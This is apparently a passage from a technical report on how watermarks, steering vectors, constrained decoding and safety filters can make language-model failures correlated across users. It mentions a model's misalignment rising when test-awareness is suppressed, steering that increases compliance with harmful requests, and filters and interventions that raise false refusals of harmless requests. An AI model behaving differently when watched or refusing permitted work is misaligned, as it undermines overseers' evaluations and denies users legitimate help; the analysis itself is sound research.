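Their remedy is to generate two to four watermarked responses and have a separate model pick the best. This largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness, whereas picking the most fluent response worked no better than picking at random. This method doesn't work with standard Gumbel-max, which gives the same response to a prompt every time, so the researchers added randomness and gave up the distortion-free guarantee. A provider would also have to pay for the extra responses and send every customer's answer through the model that picks the best one, which adds another shared component.

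### Tests that found no loss of quality

Companies that have developed watermarks report much better results. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and an unwatermarked one to others. Across about 20 million responses, it found no significant difference in the share that got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People who compared answers side by side in a controlled study also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic's internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text.

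Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal preserved accuracy on 12 benchmarks and made no noticeable difference to quality in 6,000 comparisons across five languages. According to 樊, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of performance on several benchmarks when it watermarked its Astra model. Mistral found no significant difference in quality or in scores on benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

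Aaronson argues that watermarking need not conflict with quality, because a model's answer is one of a vast number that are about equally good. This is convincing for the wording of an essay, but less so when the answer is a date or "Yes" or "No", where the alternatives are not equally good.

Different test conditions may partly explain why these results conflict with the two academic papers. The live test had far more data and used a commercial model with real requests. Sander and colleagues ran their benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6, while Verma and colleagues found appreciable damage only above that value. Some providers now fix the temperature at 1, so tests at lower settings may understate the effect on their users.

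### What average quality tests miss

The live test makes a large, general loss of quality unlikely, but it could easily miss shared errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million responses in the test answered the same question, and each had a 10% chance of being wrong. Without a watermark, about 200 would be wrong. With Gumbel-max and one key, either all 2,000 would be wrong or none would. If all 2,000 were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.009 percentage points, and other questions that everyone got right would offset that increase.

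Individual ratings can't show whether many other users received the same mistake. Side-by-side comparisons have a similar limit, because raters compare a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one and don't see two watermarked answers to the same prompt. A benchmark that asks each question only once can't measure agreement between answers either, so it would not have detected the shared errors that cancelled the benefit of voting in the vLLM tests.

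A better test would send each prompt many times with the watermark on and off, using several keys, and record how often two answers fail together. It should include short answers and fixed formats. The provider could run this test before release, without user ratings.

### Keys and detectors as shared components

A watermark's key or detector can also fail without changing the model's answers. Anyone who obtained the key could recognise marked text, remove the mark or forge it. Every text marked with that key would then lose some of its value as evidence, including texts published before the leak. A new key would protect only later texts, because the company cannot replace the mark in copies people have already saved.

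Changing the key regularly would limit the damage from a leak and change which questions get wrong answers. If a provider used a new key every day, everyone who asked a question might get a wrong answer on Monday and a right one on Tuesday. Over a year, a distortion-free watermark would give each user close to the normal error rate, although users who asked the same question on the same day could still all get a wrong answer. The detector would have to check all the old keys. With 365 keys, the threshold for keeping false alarms at 1% would rise from 2.33 to about 4.0 standard deviations above average, so the detector would miss more short texts.

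Mistral's system uses multiple keys and picks one of several keyrings for each request. Mistral tested between 1 and 64 keyrings. With 64, the correlation between users who ask the same question is at most 1/64. If 1,000 people ask it and the error rate is 10%, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers is at most 39, compared with 300 for a single Gumbel-max key. Mistral reports that its preferred versions detect 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a target false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. This suggests that detection can remain practical when users' answers are more independent. Someone who broke into the system that stores the keys might still steal all of them.

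Detector errors affect people who may never have used the model. OpenAI's published results use a target false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 1,000 of every 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves would appear to carry the watermark. As described in the previous section, an unlucky key can raise the scores of all texts that share certain stock phrases, so the false alarms may fall mainly on one kind of writing. Asking a second school to check an essay doesn't help if it uses the same detector. If five companies' detectors each have a 1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, checking a student's own essay against all five raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%.

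Missed watermarks can also cluster by subject. OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token psychology passages and about 80% of 200-token ones. Rijo reports that it did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. An organisation that checks mostly mathematical texts would therefore miss many more watermarks than the psychology figures suggest.

OpenAI and Anthropic currently restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, while Anthropic gives access to groups such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, and to some businesses. This limits how many people could be wrongly accused because of a faulty detector, but leaves fewer outsiders able to check whether the detector works.

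## Do steering vectors shift every user's output in the same direction?

A steering vector, unlike a watermark, acts on the model's activations. If a provider added one vector to its model, every user's activations would move by the same amount in the same direction. The effect on their answers would still depend on the prompt, and would sometimes reverse.

### Making and applying a steering vector

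Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the usual recipe. To build a vector for agreeing with the user, for example, researchers collect questions with two possible answers, one that agrees and one that does not. They run the model on each question with each answer and record the activations h at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

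v = average of (h with the behaviour − h without it)

When the model runs, software replaces h at that layer with h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Persona vectors, a method from 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), creating them requires only a written description of a trait, and developers can also use them to monitor a model without changing it.

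Suppose a model's activations are two numbers. On the first question they are (3, 1) when it agrees and (1, 1) when it disagrees, a difference of (2, 0). On the second they are (2, 3) and (2, 1), a difference of (0, 2). The steering vector is the average difference, v = (1, 1). Suppose also that the score of "Yes" exceeds the score of "No" by the sum of the two numbers. With α = 1, adding v increases this lead by 2 on every prompt, but the probabilities change by very different amounts.

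| Activations before steering | Lead of "Yes" | Chance of "Yes" before | Chance of "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Steering has the largest effect on prompts where the model's answer was least certain beforehand. If "Yes" is the wrong answer to all three prompts, steering raises the error rate by 38 percentage points on the second and by less than two on the third.

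Steering also keeps each person's random draw independent of the others, unlike a Gumbel-max watermark. If 1,000 people send the second prompt, about 881 of them get "Yes". Greedy decoding has no random draws, so if "No" leads by 1 before steering, a push of 2 changes the answer to "Yes" for everyone who sends that prompt.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one internal direction turned up, a "feature" that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found this direction with dictionary learning, which searches a model's activations for interpretable directions, rather than by comparing pairs of prompts. Anthropic then added it to the model's activations, as with other steering vectors.

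With steering, most of the model's replies began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model advised spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it wrote a love story about a car. In Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

Strong enough steering can therefore outweigh the differences between prompts. These answers all shared a subject, but not all were failures, since Golden Gate is a suitable name for a pelican. The change was also intentional, and it affected only people who clicked a bridge icon to use the model.

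### The same push can have opposite effects

In the tiny model, the vector changes the scores by the same amount on every prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a similar approximation, in which the effect of steering depends only on how the added direction translates into token scores. If this held exactly for real models, the size of a vector's effect on probabilities could vary between prompts, but the vector could never help on one prompt and backfire on another.

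Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors can shift a model's output in the opposite direction to the one intended. They tested 40 sets of questions on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and measured how the difference between the scores of each question's two answers changed with the strength of steering. The effect varied widely within every set, and in several sets it was the reverse of what was intended for almost half of the inputs.

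Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. For some behaviours the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A", and for others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. The vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, but less well on average. This matters because companies that build on one model add their own instructions. Similar behaviours were hard to steer in both models, so two providers could have trouble steering the same ones.

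Later work has partly explained this unreliability but has not removed it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The vectors from all seven had the desired effect on average, but often had the opposite effect. Vectors were more effective when they were averages of differences that pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) confirmed this on 36 sets of questions. The vector in the example above is poor by this measure, because its two differences, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are at right angles.

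A method that works on one model may also fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three related techniques, but not the mean-difference method itself, on up to 36 models. Many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

Three studies from 2026 make it harder still to predict which way an answer will move:

- *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added to the activations.
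- *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old one.
- Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

The result about labels implies that the same vector could push customers' decisions in opposite directions when they ask for coded answers. A vector that favours the token "A" would push towards approval at a company that uses "A" for "approve", and towards rejection at one that uses it for "reject".

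### How reversals can correlate failures

Reversals can make failures more correlated even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its answers to every prompt. A provider adds a steering vector that cuts the rate to 2% on 60% of prompts but raises it to 22% on the other 40%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that two people who send the same prompt both get the mistake rises from 1% to nearly 2%, which raises the failure correlation ρ from 0 to about 0.11.

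If two users' prompts are unrelated, the correlation ρ stays at zero. In practice, outputs may tend to shift in the same direction for people who use the same app or write in the same language.

### Side effects on other behaviour

A steering vector rarely changes only the behaviour it targets. Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) steered three open models and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random vector.

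A single pattern, mainly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Providers that steer for unrelated reasons could therefore make their models wordier or terser in much the same way. But when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged.

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity in direction between two steering vectors, which developers sometimes use to check for side effects, explains at most 23% of the variation in those effects. One reason is that the effects are not symmetrical. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Forecasts based on how a perturbation propagates through the unsteered model did better, correctly predicting the direction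 of 68% to 78% of the major side effects.

The effects can include changes in social bias and political answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, found that turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, whereas a feature for immigration increased them by only 4%. But a feature for neutrality reduced all nine kinds of social bias that Anthropic measured with one benchmark.

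If the training examples of a desired behaviour happen to share a topic or a writing style, the steering vector contains that too, and the model receives it with every prompt. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted an irrelevant topic in the training data. Ordinary steering became 46% less effective, compared with 12% for a version that filters out such confounds. Unlike CrowdStrike's bug, which stayed hidden until a particular rule arrived, a confound like this does not need an unusual prompt to trigger it.

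### Accuracy, refusals and variety

Moderate steering often has little effect on scores on standard tests. Anthropic varied the strength from −20 to 20 and found that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 for all 29 features but fell sharply outside that range. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy typically changed by less than 5%, although steering made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

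These tests may miss other kinds of damage. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which tests interventions meant to prevent misuse, found almost no loss in general knowledge or mathematics but lower scores in coding and using software tools. Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice tests can miss harm to a model's written answers.

Refusals are more sensitive. *Constitutional adapters* reports that its safety interventions, at the default strength, raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. This increase doesn't show that the false refusals are correlated.

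*IDEEA* (2026) describes a case closer to a common failure. When researchers steered Llama 2 7B towards truthfulness, it declined to answer 31% of the questions. The model already had a strong tendency to write "I have no comment", which counts as truthful. People with unrelated questions could therefore get the same useless reply. When the researchers chose the steering direction for each input based on its activations, the model mostly avoided this problem.

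The evidence on whether steering reduces variety is mixed. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of the OLMo 2 model towards four faults, such as toxicity and flattery. They measured variety by how far a set of answers could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses further. In seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, stronger steering made the set of answers more repetitive. Individual answers lost less variety, so someone reading only one might not notice.

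By contrast, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that steering usually increased the variety of text in languages with little training data, particularly in smaller models, though it sometimes had the opposite effect. Whether steering makes models' already similar outputs more alike therefore depends on the vector, the layer and the model.

### A limit instead of a constant push

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested an intervention that acts only when needed. They had models play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a jester, and compared the activations with those of the model's usual helpful character. They called the average difference the "Assistant Axis". Long conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature tended to move models away from the assistant end of this axis. Models were more likely to behave harmfully when they were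 further from that end.

The method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ along the axis v, which has length one:

h becomes h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If τ is 3, the formula raises a position of 1 to 3 but does not change a position of 5. On prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

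But the limit was set using English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where one of the same models, Qwen3-32B, normally sits on the axis in 31 languages. Only English was above the limit. The cap would leave the model's average English state alone but shift its average state in the other 30 languages, with the largest shifts in those with the least text on the web. If the shift made answers worse, speakers of a language such as Swahili would share the problem, and tests in English would not reveal it.

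Yoo and colleagues' experiments with ordinary steering are fairly reassuring. Across nine languages, steering strongly towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. They did not measure whether the cap makes answers worse.

### Does any provider steer its assistant by default?

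As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any provider applies a steering vector to its main assistant by default. The known uses are demonstrations and tests. Golden Gate Claude was a research demonstration, and ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes Steer, a tool from Ramp for experimenting with steering on an open Google model. In one test, described in *Balancing rigor and utility*, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%.

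Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a provider used steering, because a change to the weights can have the same effect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics, and ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit was equivalent to pushing the activations in a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the input.

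Steering therefore risks a correlated failure only if a provider adopts it. If one did, the harm would fall mainly on customers whose prompts the vector pushed the wrong way, and the provider would have to look for such prompts in every language it serves. It could then end the harm by setting the steering strength, α, to zero, much as Anthropic took Golden Gate Claude offline after 24 hours.

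## Does constrained decoding repeat the same distortion for everyone who uses a format?

Unlike steering, constrained decoding is in everyday commercial use. Developers turn it on when a program will read the model's output. A program that handles refund requests, for example, may need JSON, a format that stores data in labelled fields, and may fail if a single bracket is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a way for developers to enforce a JSON schema, which lists the required fields and the kind of value each can hold. Everyone who uses the same feature of an app will usually get the same schema, along with any distortion it causes.

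### How a format becomes a set of allowed tokens

A schema or a grammar (a set of rules for building texts) determines which complete outputs are valid. As the model writes, software called a grammar engine tracks the output so far and blocks every token that can't lead to a valid one. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, as top-k sampling does. If the schema requires a number next, only tokens that can begin a number keep any probability. The allowed set changes as the output grows, so vLLM updates it for every token (Red Hat, 2025). The sampler then chooses from the allowed tokens. It can use greedy decoding, top-k sampling or other methods, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023).

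### How blocking tokens can reverse an answer

The engine checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete one from there. Suppose a company asks a model whether a customer should get a refund, and the schema accepts only "Refund" or "No refund". Without the schema, the model would start with "No" 90% of the time, nearly always to write "No problem, I'd refund them". Only 1% of the answers starting with "No" would be "No refund". The model would start with "Refund" the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those answers would end there, as the schema requires.

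| Output | No constraint | Retry until valid | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | 9.0% | 90.9% | 10% |
| "No refund" | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Among valid answers, the model gives "Refund" a probability of 91% and "No refund" 9%. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would preserve those probabilities, but it would take about ten attempts on average. Constrained decoding takes one attempt but returns "No refund" 90% of the time, because the engine allows "No" as the start of a valid answer and then allows only "refund" after it.

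Everyone who sends this prompt with this schema faces the same bias, and drawing separate random samples does not remove it. With greedy decoding, they all get "No refund".

If the customer deserved a refund, the constraint also makes the errors harder to notice. Nine outputs in ten are wrong but look normal, whereas without the constraint nine in ten would be unusable, which the program could detect and try again. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, calls this case "wrong answer, valid schema".

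A bias like this can correlate failures even if it affects few prompts. Suppose a program that retries until it gets a valid output has a 9.1% error rate on every prompt. Constrained decoding raises the rate to 90% on one prompt in a hundred and leaves the others unchanged. The average error rate rises only to 9.9%, but the correlation ρ between the failures of two users who send the same prompt rises from 0 to about 0.07.

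The size of the bias depends on how much the allowed tokens differ in their chances of leading to a valid output. If those chances were 95% after "No" and 99% after "Refund", constrained decoding would return "No refund" 90% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a program that retried. Explaining the format clearly in the prompt can reduce the bias, because the model then breaks the format less often.

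### Measuring and correcting the bias

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the bias in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and whenever it started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000.

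Removing the bias takes one extra factor:

corrected p(v) ∝ p(v) × c(v)

Here c(v) is the chance that the model, without any constraint, would continue from token v to a valid output. In the refund example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "No" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "Refund", which restores the ratio of 9% to 91%. Ordinary constrained decoding in effect sets c to 1 for every allowed token. Calculating c exactly is impractical for a real model because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

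Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c by trial and error. It starts as ordinary constrained decoding. After each output, it records how much probability the engine blocked along the way and lowers its estimate of c for outputs that begin the same way. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become exact.

In tests with the model Mistral-7B, which generated 2,000 outputs per problem with each method, ASAp roughly halved the measured distance from the undistorted distribution on 30 programming problems. On six other problems, which involved parsing English sentences, the distance increased slightly.

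Reducing the bias did not always produce more correct answers. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution 1,588 times and ordinary constrained decoding only 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and ordinary constrained decoding was correct 363 times, because the bias happened to favour the most likely output. On some problems, ASAp had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can avoid an invalid output only after encountering it, which takes a long time when there are many.

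Later methods are more exact or much faster. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) removes the bias by discarding invalid outputs and recording which beginnings led to them. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead trained a small program to predict c from information that the grammar engine already has. Training required 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the best versions came four to five times closer to the undistorted distribution than ordinary constrained decoding did, and they took at most 25% longer to run. A provider could therefore correct much of the bias in a widely used format with little extra computation, although it would have to retrain the program for each model.

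### Does a required format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about how much harm formats do in practice. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The effect depended on the task. On DDXPlus, a classification task, they found that a JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

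In Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, the company .txt, which makes the grammar engine Outlines, disputed the finding about reasoning. Kurt pointed out that the study had used different prompts for free text and for JSON. On one task, the JSON prompt included an instruction to use a "tool" but did not mention JSON or name the fields. The study had also used a second language model to extract answers from the free text. On one set of outputs, measured accuracy was 57% with this method and 35% with a strict search pattern.

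When Kurt repeated three of the tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on school mathematics, from 73% to 77% on joining the last letters of names, and from 41% to 44% on tracking swapped objects. Kurt's company sells this technology, and the rerun covered only one model. But Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and also found small gains, about three percentage points on each task with the best of four engines.

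Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separately measured the effects of asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with constrained decoding. On average across six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, 36 already showed one with the prompt alone. Most of the harm therefore came from asking for the format, and would not show up in a comparison of outputs with constrained decoding switched on and off.

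The loss was also largely avoidable. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it.

One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, failed badly when the engine enforced formats other than JSON. On competition mathematics, asking for XML, another way of labelling data, lowered its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, but enforcing XML lowered it by 59. The model often wrote a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, in place of the answer. With the same XML prompt and grammar, it scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats. If a company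 that enforced XML switched from the old model to the new one, most of its mathematics answers could have become wrong at once, a problem that a company using JSON would not have noticed.

The most recent test is more favourable to constrained decoding. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with identical prompts and required formats. They found that enforcing the format, together with simple limits on the answer, consistently improved accuracy, by up to 17.4%. Most of the gain came from the limits, such as a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters.

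Nguyen and colleagues also prove that constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the schema allows that answer and the preceding reasoning is the same. This is compatible with the bias that Park and colleagues found, because the two groups use different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues compare constrained decoding with a single unconstrained attempt and count every invalid output as wrong, while Park and colleagues compare it with the model's valid outputs. In the refund example, constrained decoding raises the probability of "Refund" from 9% to 10%, which is consistent with the proof, but it also raises the probability of "No refund" from 0.9% to 90%.

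Counting invalid outputs as wrong matters when a program could have understood them. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to answer "89,000" when the schema forbids commas. A program that allows commas would have accepted that answer, but the constraint might lead the model to write "890000" instead.

The proof requires that the schema allow the correct answer, and in practice a schema may not. If a schema accepts only whole numbers and the correct answer is 12.5, everyone who asks that question gets a wrong answer, whatever the random draw. A better grammar engine would not help, because the mistake is in the developer's schema.

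### Schemas that engines reject or fail to enforce

An engine can also enforce the format incorrectly. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. The table gives the share of schemas that each engine accepted and the share for which it produced a valid output. OpenAI's system used its own model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

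| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

Function calls, which a model uses to run other software, mostly have simple schemas, and every engine handled nearly all of those it accepted. OpenAI's system rejected most of the hard schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields, but produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines often ran out of time.

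A rejected schema causes an obvious error, which a developer will probably find before any customers are affected. It is more dangerous for an engine to accept a schema and then ignore part of it. Geng and colleagues checked for this with an official test suite that covers 45 categories of JSON Schema features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, compared with eight for Outlines, seven for Llama.cpp and one for Guidance. (The Guidance project also publishes the benchmark.)

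These failures depend mainly on the schema and the engine, so they repeat for everyone who uses the same combination. Suppose a shop's schema caps discounts at 20%, but the engine doesn't enforce the cap. The shop then relies on the model to stay within the limit, and a prompt that gets one customer 50% off will probably work for others.

The benchmark dates from January 2025, and developers have since changed the engines. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that a new version of XGrammar produced valid function calls 100% of the time in tests on four models.

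### A few engines behind many services

Many companies that run language models use the same few constrained decoding engines. On PyPI, the Python package registry, XGrammar's developers describe it as the default engine in most serving software, including vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. It is also the default in Modular's MAX, according to Modular's *DEFAULT_STRUCTURED_OUTPUT_BACKEND*. MLC thanks xAI, DeepSeek, Databricks and the team behind Google's Vertex AI for their support and collaboration, and writes that leading AI laboratories have adopted the new version of XGrammar.

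The main alternative, llguidance, is also widely shared. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description* lists vLLM, SGLang and Chromium-based browsers among the software that can use it. None of these sources gives each engine's share of traffic.

XGrammar-2 can also spread a mistake from one schema to others because it saves the compiled rules for common parts, such as a text field, and reuses them. In a test with 50 tools, it reused nearly half of the structures. Reuse saves a lot of time, but an error in the rule for text fields could affect many unrelated schemas.

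In 2025, a flaw in XGrammar also affected software that relied on it. Before version 0.1.18, XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in memory without limit. An attacker could therefore fill a server's memory and stop it from working for all its users, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-32381 Detail*. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) explains that vLLM was vulnerable too, because XGrammar was its default engine.

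Switching to another engine might not have helped. A month earlier, OSV's *CVE-2025-29770* (2025) had described almost the same flaw in vLLM's use of Outlines, which stored its compiled grammars on disk.

Both flaws could stop a server from answering, but neither made its answers wrong. No public record seems to exist of a grammar engine giving wrong answers to many companies' customers at once. However, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which introduces a competing engine, reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

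### Do formats make outputs more alike?

Constrained decoding can reduce variety even when no answer is wrong. Özgü and colleagues apply the grammar from the binary-string test to a model that gives every string the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. Constrained decoding returns 00000 half the time, because half of the model's strings start with 0 and 00000 is the only one of those that the grammar accepts. The chance that two users receive the same string rises from about 6% to 27%, even though their random draws are still independent. A fixed JSON template can also synchronise watermarked answers, as the vLLM tests showed.

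Formatting in the prompt can have a similar effect without blocking any tokens. Chat models normally receive each message inside a chat template, a set of hidden markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) compared this template with the bare instruction across five models and nine tasks. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When one model wrote 1,024 news headlines, they were mostly science stories with the template but covered a wide range of topics without it.

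A higher temperature did not restore the variety, and even plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" reduced it. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate the template with a narrow range of replies. Removing the template could reduce accuracy in mathematics and instruction following, which they found depends on using the same format as in training. Chat products generally use such templates already, so this loss of variety makes their outputs more similar even before a provider adds any sampling intervention.

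## What happens when a safety filter is wrong for everyone at once?

Unlike a format rule, which changes what a model writes, a safety filter determines whether the user receives a response at all. When a filter mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one, every user whose request triggers that mistake gets a false refusal. Sampling each response independently offers little protection, because many filters act before the model samples its first token.

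### Word lists, prompt classifiers and answer classifiers

The simplest filter is a fixed list of words or names. Software checks each request or answer against the list and blocks it if it finds a match, whatever the context.

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The provider sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. Some classifiers check only the prompt. Developers can download classifiers known as guard models and run them alongside any language model.

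Other classifiers check the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's activations, gives each exchange a running score. If the score passes a threshold, the system calls a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached the second classifier.

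A single flag blocks the rest of the answer, so a brief error can have a large effect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a block.

### When do two users get the same false refusal?

If two people send the same prompt, a word list blocks both or neither, so the failure correlation ρ between their requests is 1. Rewording the prompt helps only if the new version leaves out the listed word.

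A classifier that checks prompts is almost as consistent on identical text, because it usually involves no random draw. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran each of 25 combinations of model and test set with three random seeds. The standard deviation of the error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points and usually zero.

When people word the same question differently, a classifier's errors cluster by topic. Suppose household poisons account for 1% of harmless prompts, and a classifier wrongly flags 40% of those prompts and 0.1% of all others, for an overall rate of about 0.5%. If two people ask the same question in their own words, and errors on different wordings are independent within each topic, both people get a refusal 0.16% of the time. That is 64 times the rate for fully independent errors, and the correlation ρ is about 0.32.

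Real guards' errors follow patterns. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used separate models to predict when a guard was wrong, on a kind of data those models had not seen. A baseline that always predicts the guard is right would be correct as often as the guard itself. Models that learned from examples in their prompts beat this baseline by 15.8 percentage points on average, which would hardly be possible if the errors were random. The gain was smaller for a more accurate guard.

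Chance plays a larger role when a classifier checks answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a harmless question trigger the filter. If 1,000 people ask it, the filter blocks about 300 of them, and most of those people would succeed if they asked once more. A Gumbel-max watermark with one fixed key would remove this protection by giving everyone the same answer.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

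In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not say the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, it ended the chat whenever a prompt contained the name, even in the middle of a conversation. When people asked "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted what it had written and displayed an error message, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database.

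Users soon found five more names with the same effect:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor
- Jonathan Turley, a law professor
- Jonathan Zittrain, also a law professor
- David Faber, a television news anchor
- Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API. Comparing the app with the API is close to a test with the intervention switched on and off. The two can differ in other ways, such as their system prompts, but such a consistent error suggests a filter in the app rather than a fault in the model.

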